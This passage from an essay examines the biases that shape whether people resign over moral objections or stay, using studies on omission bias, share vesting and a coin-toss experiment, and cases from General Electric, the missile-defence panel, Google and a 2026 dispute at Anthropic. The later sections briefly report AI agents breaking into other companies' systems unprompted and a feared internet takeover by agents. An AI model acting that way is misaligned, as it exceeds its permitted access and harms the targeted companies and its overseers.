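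So Ben may think somewhat better of the ministry than a colleague who was assigned there, but there is little reason to expect bad news to make him more loyal. The same goes for his plan to reform it from inside. If ministers ignore his memos, he will probably lose some faith in the plan, unless he has fallen into Thomson's effectiveness trap and is saving his influence for later. Someone who plans to leave can also become attached to that plan. If Ana drafted her resignation letter in March and told her friends about it, she may be reluctant to give up on resigning in May, even if the ministry has started to listen.

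### Whether staying counts as doing something

People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than a harmful failure to act, even when the intention and the result are the same. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, called this omission bias. They gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player who will play the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it himself while John says nothing. In both endings, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins.

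Students often rated John as less immoral when he kept quiet, and those who did tended to think his silence had not caused the stomach ache. The students had read both endings side by side, so critics wondered whether the comparison created the effect. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, 2020) showed each of 313 people only one ending per story, and these people still judged the harmful act more harshly than the harmful inaction (d = 0.45 to 0.47).

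Omission bias could push someone who is thinking of resigning either way. The engineer could hold back 250 faulty brakes by staying. If she thinks of resigning as the act, she will see the harm from those brakes as something she causes, and omission bias should make her want to stay. If she thinks of staying as taking part in the firm's business every day, then leaving means doing less, and she will see the harm as something she merely fails to prevent. Management researchers sometimes treat persistence as an act in this second way. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who ran experiments with innovation managers, call persisting with a failing project an error of commission and abandoning a promising one too early an error of omission.

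A person's duties limit which description she can honestly use. Ben writes speeches defending the policy and can hardly call that inaction, but an accountant down the corridor might describe her own work that way. Where both descriptions are plausible, someone can choose the one that suits what she already wants to do. Spranca and colleagues found that people excuse omissions partly because the harm would have happened even if the person had been absent. This excuse would come easily to the engineer, who will be absent when her successor signs for the brakes, even though she will be absent because she decided to leave.

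### What leaving costs from month to month

Many companies pay employees partly in shares that vest gradually. Suppose the lift firm promised the engineer shares worth 240,000 dollars over four years. If she leaves during the first year, she receives none of them. A quarter of the shares vest at the end of that year, and the rest vest in equal monthly parts over the next three years.

| Months worked | Value of shares she owns | Value she gives up by leaving | Gain from staying one more month |
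|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $0 | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| 12 | $60,000 | $180,000 | $5,000 |
| 24 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $5,000 |
| 36 | $180,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| 47 | $235,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The amount she gives up by leaving falls over time, but she would have to work up to three more years to collect all of it. The last column is closer to the choice she faces on any given day. After eleven months, she has a very good reason to wait a few weeks, provided no brakes leave the factory in the meantime. From then on, each month is worth $5,000, and she can put off leaving many times without ever deciding to stay for good.

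These figures also assume a steady share price. If the brakes she objects to sell well, the price could rise, and resigning would cost her more. If the price tripled, she would give up 360,000 dollars by leaving after two years, and each further month she stayed would be worth 15,000.

Suppose an employee would lose shares if she resigned over a brake fault. She can weigh that loss in her decision without being biased, and she engages in motivated reasoning only if it changes what she believes about the brakes. She has a motive to believe the fault is minor, because she could then keep both the shares and a clear conscience, whereas a serious fault would force her to choose between them. That motive could make her too quick to decide that a borderline test result is within the normal range.

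An outsider could check for this by reading her notes from around the twelve-month date, when the first shares vested. If the notes went from mild concern to alarm within two weeks of that date, and no new tests had taken place, the money had probably been influencing either what she believed or what she was willing to write down.

The shares she already owns give her more reason to stay silent than to stay in the job. She keeps them if she leaves quietly, but a public warning could reduce their value. After three years, a 20 per cent fall would cost her 36,000 dollars unless she could sell first, which employees of private companies often can't do.

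### Letting a coin decide

If the pressures to stay are strong enough, some people must be staying in jobs they would be happier without. It is hard to test this by comparing people who quit with people who don't, because the two groups may differ in other ways. An economist at the University of Chicago avoided this problem by asking people to let a coin toss decide.

For *Heads or Tails* (2020), Levitt opened a website in January 2013 for people who were struggling with a decision. He recruited them mainly through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, but also through other websites and the press. Visitors chose a question, said how happy they were and how likely they were to make the change, and then tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things alone for at least two months. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later, and also surveyed a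 friend or relative if they had named one. He collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. "Should I quit my job?" drew 2,186 of them, the most of any question he classed as important.

A surprising number of people followed the coin toss. Across all the questions about making a change, people who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely than those who got tails to report having made it two months later. The effect on quitting a job was much smaller. Heads raised the share who quit by about 6 points after two months and 7 points after six, so the toss changed the decision of roughly one person in fifteen.

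Six months after the toss, people who had quit rated themselves 1.9 points happier on a ten-point scale than those who hadn't. They may have been happier for other reasons, such as having a better job to go to. But chance decided who got heads, so Levitt could estimate the effect of quitting by dividing the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who quit. For the job question, his results imply that the heads group was about 0.36 points happier. Dividing that by 0.07, the difference in the share who quit, gives a gain of 5.2 points for each person who quit because of the coin.

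Few people could gain 5.2 points on a scale that stops at ten. Because the coin changed so few decisions about jobs, the calculation multiplies any chance difference between the groups by about 14. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 9.7 points, so the data suggest that quitting helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. For all the important decisions together, including breaking up with a partner and going back to school, the estimate was a more believable 2.2 points. At two months, neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

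Someone torn between two options should on average do about equally well with either. Levitt's volunteers did better if they made the change, and he concluded that people may be too cautious about important decisions. The volunteers also showed some reluctance to act early on. Two months after the coin toss, only half of those who got heads had made the change they were considering, while three-quarters of those who got tails had left things as they were. By six months, about 60 per cent of each group had followed the coin.

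The volunteers were mostly young, male and highly educated, and they liked the idea of letting a coin settle a serious matter. They were also undecided, so the results don't apply to contented employees. That matters less here, because Ana was undecided too. But she didn't resign to become happier, and she could be right to leave the ministry even if leaving made her less happy.

Levitt also relied on people's own reports of their happiness, and someone who has given up a salary has a motive to say that things are going well. He checked these reports against those of friends and relatives. Among the 323 people with both reports after six months, those who had made an important change were happier than the others by 1.34 points on their own ratings and 1.41 on their friends' and relatives' ratings. So they don't seem to have exaggerated, unless they also misled their friends and relatives,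 which Levitt accepts is possible. He had too few paired reports to repeat the check using the coin.

Another of his results looks more like self-justification. After two months, people who had made an important change because of the coin toss were much more likely to say they had decided correctly, although they weren't yet measurably happier. They may have been defending the choice, or they may have correctly expected it to pay off later. This result was not statistically significant when quitting a job was analyzed separately.

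### When the new job disappoints

Six months may be too soon to tell whether quitting was a good idea. In a 2005 study, Wendy Boswell, John Boudreau and Jan Tichy described managers whose job satisfaction was low before they changed employers, rose when they started the new job, and then declined. They called this the honeymoon-hangover effect. What Works Wellbeing's *Do all job changes increase wellbeing?* (2020) reports a similar pattern in mental health, which worsens before a job change, improves afterwards and then returns to its usual level. People tend to leave at a low point, so almost any new job will look good compared with the last few months in the old one.

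A longer study, Sons and Niessen's *Cross-Lagged Effects of Voluntary Job Changes and Well-Being* (2021), used data on 2,565 workers from 12 waves of an Australian household survey. According to HRM Online, people who chose to change jobs were more likely to have lower job satisfaction and less vitality later, mostly within the first five years. Watson's earlier analysis of the same survey found that people who changed employers were on average no better off financially, but were happier and had better jobs. The results may differ because Watson measured people soon after the change, while their satisfaction was still high, though the two studies also used different methods.

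Levitt's coin-toss experiment separates the effect of quitting from the kind of person who quits better than any of these surveys, but the surveys followed people for longer. Quitting may make undecided people happier for six months and disappoint many of them within a few years. People who resign in protest may do worse than most people who change jobs voluntarily, who usually have another job to go to.

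Some of the disappointment comes from mistakes people make before they leave, which bias them towards leaving. Anthony Klotz, whose research on styles of resignation appeared earlier, told HRM Online that people overlook the friendships and reputation they have built and will have to rebuild elsewhere. They also know the faults of the old job in detail but imagine the next one through "a very positive lens". He has seen people start to regret quitting during their notice period, once the things that annoyed them no longer mattered. Someone furious about one policy could easily make the same mistakes.

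### Regret now and regret later

People deciding whether to leave may also think about which choice they would regret. Spranca and colleagues cite an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which one investor sells his shares, another keeps his, and each would have done better to do the opposite. The one who sold feels worse because he can easily imagine having done nothing.

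Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in 1995 that regret changes with time. In the short term, people are more troubled by what they did, but when they look back over their lives, they are more troubled by what they failed to do. One reason is that people take steps to repair a bad decision or find some good in it. Another is that, as the years pass, they become more confident that what they never tried would have worked.

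If this applies to resignations, Ana will probably have her worst doubts in the first few months, and Ben may have his at sixty. By then he may be too sure that resigning would have stopped the policy. While they are still deciding, though, they can probably imagine the regret they would feel next month more easily than the regret they would feel in thirty years, which gives them another reason to stay.

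Moral decisions may be different. In the tennis story and a similar one about a witness to a car accident, Jamison and colleagues found that people expected slightly more regret from someone who had caused harm by doing nothing than from someone who had caused it by acting (d = 0.19 to 0.26). But the characters in those stories wanted the harm to happen, and participants may have thought that a man who would trick his opponent into eating the pepper was unlikely to regret it.

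### Who gets as far as leaving

Most of these pressures favour staying, so the people who leave are unlikely to be typical of those who object. Suppose 200 employees share an objection, 100 strongly and 100 mildly, and half of each group have enough savings to live on for a year.

| | Employees | Resign |
|---|---|---|
| Strong objection, savings | 50 | 20 |
| Strong objection, no savings | 50 | 5 |
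| Mild objection, savings | 50 | 5 |
| Mild objection, no savings | 50 | 0 |

Of the 30 people who resign, 25 (83 per cent) object strongly, compared with half of the whole group. Leavers care more on average, but 75 of the 170 who stay object just as strongly, so three times as many strong objectors stay as leave. The leavers are also much more likely to have savings. The example could also include anger, since an insult from a manager may be enough to make someone resign who would otherwise have stayed.

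Selection can make the beliefs of people who resign less accurate, even if nobody is angry or reasoning badly. Suppose five engineers study the same ambiguous logs and honestly estimate the chance of a serious fault at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent, when the true chance is 20 per cent. If leaving is hard enough that only someone with an estimate above 25 per cent will resign, the one who resigns believes the chance is 30 per cent, while the four who stay put it at 17.5 per cent on average. The public then hears an estimate that is too high. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

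The more a person would give up by leaving, the higher her estimate has to be before she leaves, so large sacrifices can make this problem worse. But the example assumes that all five engineers had the same evidence. If the one who said 30 per cent had run the tests herself, her estimate might be the best of the five, and the person who left would be the one who knew most. To tell whether this was the case, an outsider would need to know what each engineer had seen.

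### After the choice

After Ana resigns, she has one public act to defend, with a date and a letter attached. Ben renews his decision to stay every day, usually without noticing, and each time the policy gets a little worse, he needs only a slightly better excuse than he had the day before.

Now that Ana has left the ministry, status quo bias discourages her from going back, just as it once discouraged her from leaving. If a new minister dropped the policy and offered her the old job back, accepting would mean giving up whatever she had built outside, so she might well decide that the ministry hadn't really changed.

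## Leavers and stayers in technology disputes

Ana and Ben are invented colleagues with the same objection and information. Real colleagues rarely match so well, but disputes over technology come close because several specialists examine the same design, disagree about whether to keep working on it, and sometimes write down their reasons.

### Three engineers at General Electric

In February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in California, where they had spent most of their careers. Bridenbaugh had been reviewing the Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in steam and radioactive material if a pipe breaks in one of GE's early reactors. Tests for a newer design had revealed forces that the Mark I's designers had not allowed for. Bridenbaugh thought the plants should shut down until someone had worked out whether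 they could withstand those forces. GE and the power companies thought it was safe to keep running them in the meantime.

Other people had known of weaknesses in this type of containment and stayed in their jobs. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a safety adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended that the government stop accepting it. His colleague Joseph Hendrie found the idea appealing, but replied that reversing policy could well end nuclear power. His prediction may have been right, but it had no bearing on whether the containment would hold.

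The three engineers told Congress that an accident was certain because so many defects had accumulated in the design, construction and operation of nuclear plants. They also joined the campaign for a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power, which voters rejected by about two to one that June. They gave up secure careers, but they already belonged to the spiritual movement behind the campaign, so they had an approving audience before they left. They then set up a nuclear safety consultancy, which gave them a financial interest in the danger being real, just as the engineers who stayed had one in the plants being safe.

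The Three Mile Island accident followed in 1979, but it is weak support for the engineers' judgement because it involved another manufacturer's reactor and they had not said when an accident would happen or how severe it would be. In 2011, three reactors with Mark I containments melted down at Fukushima after a tsunami cut off their power. Bridenbaugh, who could have claimed vindication, told ABC News that he believed the flaw he had resigned over had been corrected there.

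The changes that American regulators required to the Mark I are the best evidence in the case. They show that the defect was real, and engineers who had stayed in the industry did much of the work to correct it. Nobody can say whether those engineers would have done it as quickly if the three men who resigned had kept quiet.

### The missile-defence panel

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas joined a panel advising the US government on the software for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles. The work paid $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned within weeks and sent a set of short papers with his resignation to explain why. *American Scientist* published them that autumn.

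He argued that large programs become reliable only through use, as people find and fix the faults. The shield's software would have to work the first time, against weapons and decoys its programmers could only guess at, in a battle too short for repairs. No test could reproduce that battle, so nobody would ever have good reason to trust the system.

Two of the panel's members, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, debated Parnas at MIT that October. In its report, the panel agreed with him that the highly centralised designs proposed at the time were a mistake, but it thought a looser network, whose parts could work and be tested separately, was feasible. Parnas didn't think dividing up the system would make the whole easier to trust.

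Parnas later wrote that people working on the programme had given him reasons for staying that did not depend on the shield working. They told him that the money would be spent anyway, so they might as well put it into good research, and that his resignation would not stop anything. This is a leaver's report of what stayers said, but it is plausible, since the programme was a large source of research funds. Parnas gave up the fee when he resigned. He had also advised the US Navy for years, so a general dislike of military work doesn't explain his exit. But he was known for criticising how people wrote software, and his conclusion suited that reputation.

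The United States never built the shield, so no test settled the disagreement between Parnas and the panel about its software. They may not have been contradicting each other. Parnas asked whether anyone could trust the system enough to stop fearing nuclear weapons, while the panel asked whether engineers could build something useful. Because they applied different standards, both sides could feel that the facts supported them.

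### A censored search engine at Google

In August 2018 *The Intercept* reported that Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Jack Poulson, a research scientist at the company, raised objections with his managers and resigned at the end of the month. He wrote in his resignation letter that he was leaving to avoid contributing to, or profiting from, the erosion of protections for dissidents. This reason concerned his own complicity, so no later event could refute it. He also predicted that other governments would use Google's concessions to China to demand the same.

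About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter asking for more openness about projects such as Dragonfly. In November, a group of employees publicly called on Google to cancel Dragonfly, and hundreds more added their names. They kept their salaries and their access to internal discussions but risked displeasing their managers. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who stayed until early 2019, collected pledges of money to support colleagues who might strike or resign.

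Google's chief executive soon confirmed that the prototype existed, so Poulson and the protesters had been right about the basic facts. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project. Poulson had written to senators about it, employees had protested, and *The Intercept* reported that the company's own privacy staff had fought the project's managers over its use of data. Someone inside had also leaked the plan. The cancellation could have resulted partly from Poulson's exit or entirely from the actions of people who stayed. His prediction about other governments was never properly tested, because Google didn't launch the product.

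### The researchers who agreed with Coxon

The dispute at Anthropic in September 2026 is a closer match, because people who stayed agreed in writing with much of what Jacob Coxon said as he left. According to Stanciuc, Coxon was quitting the AI industry altogether. Evan Hubinger conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he also wrote that he believed it was "trying its best", in a post reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

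That is a kind thing to say about colleagues, but a team can try its best at something it shouldn't be doing. Hubinger had given fuller reasons when he joined Anthropic in 2023. He was already pessimistic about the risk, and he accepted that the company's work increased competition between laboratories, but he thought his safety research would be more useful if he was closer to the most capable models. Since he held those views before he worked there, years of pay and friendship at the company can't have produced them, though they may have made him less willing to reconsider.

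Samuel Marks wrote bluntly that developers carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Someone trying to flatter his employer would probably have left out the first reason. Marks said he worked there because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely. That is a modest claim, but outsiders cannot check it.

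Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade, and people tend to overestimate how generously they would behave. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do it once the company went public. The question is a little unfair, since giving up his shares would not make anyone safer.

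*Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025) is the fullest account, in which Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a grant-making foundation to join Anthropic and help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He saw a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He thought no company had an adequate plan, and that the medical and economic benefits did not justify the risk. In his view, the only viable excuse for building superintelligence was that somebody else would build it anyway.

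Carlsmith faced a choice like that of George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, and took the job. He thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it, because a leading company can study dangerous models, publish what it learns and support regulation. But he warned that imagining the industry without Anthropic can mislead unless one also asks what all its staff would be doing instead. He added that even a harmful organisation could be the right place for a particular person to work.

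He also listed ways the job might bias him. The company might be an echo chamber, and his salary and shares would give him a reason to want it to succeed. He planned to keep talking to people with other views and to make sure he could afford to leave. If he could no longer write freely in public, he said, he would treat that as a strong reason to go.

Readers challenged Carlsmith about his shares, and one argued that a person who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying it isn't. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would accept the equity for now. He gave selfless reasons, such as having more to donate, and ordinary ones, such as security and perhaps raising children. An Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that he had never noticed his shares affecting his decisions, and another reader pointed out that people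 don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take his word. He thought his friends and his high-status job biased him far more than the money did.

Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and that he wished he were more confident it would. Future readers can compare his actions with what he wrote, though his candour doesn't make him right. If that time seems to have come and he is still at Anthropic, he will have to explain why.

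### The chief executive's answer

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published the same weekend, he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems in July without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

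However, he wanted to slow progress, not stop it. He argued that if careful companies did not build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would control it. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) compared Coxon's position with Amodei's. Coxon thought that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and that a private company shouldn't launch the final stage of AI development. Amodei ruled out a halt and offered to let outsiders watch. From this, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", and that the two men had never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control.

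The last part goes too far, since by November Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators. Amodei and Coxon may well also disagree about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He had suggested in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that opinions of the company depend on how hard one thinks the problem is. Anthropic looks like a good place to be if careful work can solve the problem, but if it is much harder, a careful company may get the same result as a careless one.

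Joe Benton took a different course from both Coxon and Hubinger. He backed Coxon's account as a former employee, having left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) said he was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks. He wrote that his former colleagues felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

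Benton believed that politicians would not restrain the companies while outsiders could not see what was happening inside them. That may be correct, but the belief also makes his new job important. Amodei named METR in his essay as the kind of evaluator he had in mind, so Benton and the chief executive he had just left both stood to gain if people came to trust outside inspection.

### The founders as leavers

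Dario Amodei led much of the research behind OpenAI's early language models before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. They were unhappy with OpenAI's direction but said little about it in public at first, so they were closer to quiet leavers than to protest resigners.

Most people who resign over an objection give up the work they object to, but Amodei and his colleagues continued it under their own control. Their exit fits the belief that AI's risks depend heavily on who builds it and how, which Amodei calls part of his answer to whether he should work in the field at all. That belief justifies both leaving OpenAI and staying at Anthropic, and acting on it has made them extremely rich. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wrote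 that coordinated pacing would let companies do vital safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. If so, it would cost Anthropic much less than stopping alone.

He also judged that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", while admitting many mistakes. He said the company had several times given up revenue and part of its lead for its mission. But Stanciuc notes that in February 2026 the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety policy. A list of good and bad decisions can't show whether the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, as he claims, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the company.

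Part of the claim is easier to test. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A researcher could interview the companies' recruiters and check whether that interest grew after they heard from the recruits. Amodei also accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, so the researcher would need to weigh any improvement in safety against the time lost to that acceleration.

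### Why it is hard to know from the inside

Someone who works on a dangerous technology seldom sees events that could correct her beliefs about it. Three years passed before an accident partly resembled what the GE engineers had warned of, and Parnas's claim was never tested. A person can build a career, a circle of friends and a public reputation on a belief before anything happens that might contradict it.

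Specialists can disagree about what an incident means. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins at other companies mainly as operational failures, because the tests should not have been connected to the internet. After finding a fourth case in September, it put more weight on the models' own reckless reasoning. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that Coxon saw the incidents as a reason to speak out, while the security researcher Artem Dinaburg saw them as security failures that better practices could address. Both interpretations suit the people who hold them, since Coxon resigned and Dinaburg works for a security company.

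High stakes make self-serving bias harder to notice in oneself. Suppose a safety researcher's work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average. But if her work also makes the company's models easier to sell, which speeds up the race and raises the chance by two in a million, it causes 8,000 deaths on balance. Nobody could detect either change when informed people's estimates of the total risk run from almost zero to more than 10 per cent. Whether she believes her work helps or harms, thousands of lives seem to depend on her choice, and her salary or her clear conscience looks trivial by comparison. She can sincerely feel that she is ignoring her own interests, even if they influenced what she believes.

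Kunda argued that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that would convince a dispassionate observer. This limit is weak in technology disputes, because almost any conclusion about one person's effect can be plausibly justified.

Nathan Lambert's criticism of the laboratories suggests that social pressure also affects those who stay. He writes that his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic often find that people inside operate with "a religious energy". Many of these researchers expect AI that improves itself to progress explosively, and Lambert thinks their past success has made them overconfident about this. He expects much smaller gains, because people would still limit how fast a company can build models and decide where to spend its resources.

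If he is right, leaving doesn't solve the problem. Coxon spent three years in these companies and still believed their forecasts when he left. He gave up his shares because of the risk, and Hubinger is devoting his career to it, but both could be greatly overestimating it. A shared culture can't by itself explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. The explanation must also involve some difference between them, such as how much each thought he could do from inside.

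Lambert's evidence is mostly his own encounters and those of his friends, who work in the same field and may share a culture of their own. He concedes that the insiders have forecast AI's progress better than he could have. The culture might also distort judgment in the opposite direction, since people who hear a 10 per cent chance of extinction discussed over lunch every week may come to find it bearable and so stay more easily.

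### Which beliefs mirror each other

"My presence restrains them" and "my exit will wake them" justify opposite choices in similar ways. Both beliefs make the speaker important, present her choice as the one that helps most, and depend on a comparison with something that did not happen. Google's protesters could have held the first belief and Poulson the second, and both could have pointed to the same cancellation as proof.

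A leaver can test her belief about her influence sooner than a stayer can. If she expected her resignation to get people's attention, she can see within a few weeks whether anybody responded. A stayer can believe for years that he is restraining the company, because the evidence consists largely of things it didn't do. To test this, he could keep a list of the decisions that changed after he objected and the objections he lost. If no decisions have changed after two years, he has reason to doubt his influence.

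A stayer who says of the organisation "they are doing their best" and a leaver who says "they are reckless" each make their own choice look sensible. Hubinger and Coxon disagreed less than one would expect, because each conceded part of the other's case.

Other beliefs common among stayers have no counterpart among leavers. "Someone worse would replace me" is a claim about the labour market, and people can sometimes check it by finding out who got the job. The closest a leaver comes is to say "I won't be part of this", as Poulson did, which isn't a forecast. A stayer who relies on a replacement he has never met has more room for wishful thinking than a leaver who makes no claim about results, though the leaver may still be wrong to go.

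People who stay can promise to leave if things get worse. Carlsmith said something like this about himself, and Amodei said it about his company. The promise lets people justify accepting a risk now by a decision they expect to make later, when they may have more shares, closer friends and a higher tolerance for bad news. Such promises aren't always empty, since Rotblat did eventually leave the atomic bomb project. Few people who resign make a similar promise to return if things improve.

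These disputes are a poor basis for estimating how often either side deceives itself. They became famous mostly because someone left and made a good story of it. GE's silent engineers left hardly any record of their reasons, and the Anthropic staff who answered Coxon are the ones who felt able to agree with him in public. Coxon and Hubinger are the best-matched pair, but they are still a poor match, because Coxon had trained models at Anthropic for four months, while Hubinger had worked on safety there for years and had much more to leave behind.
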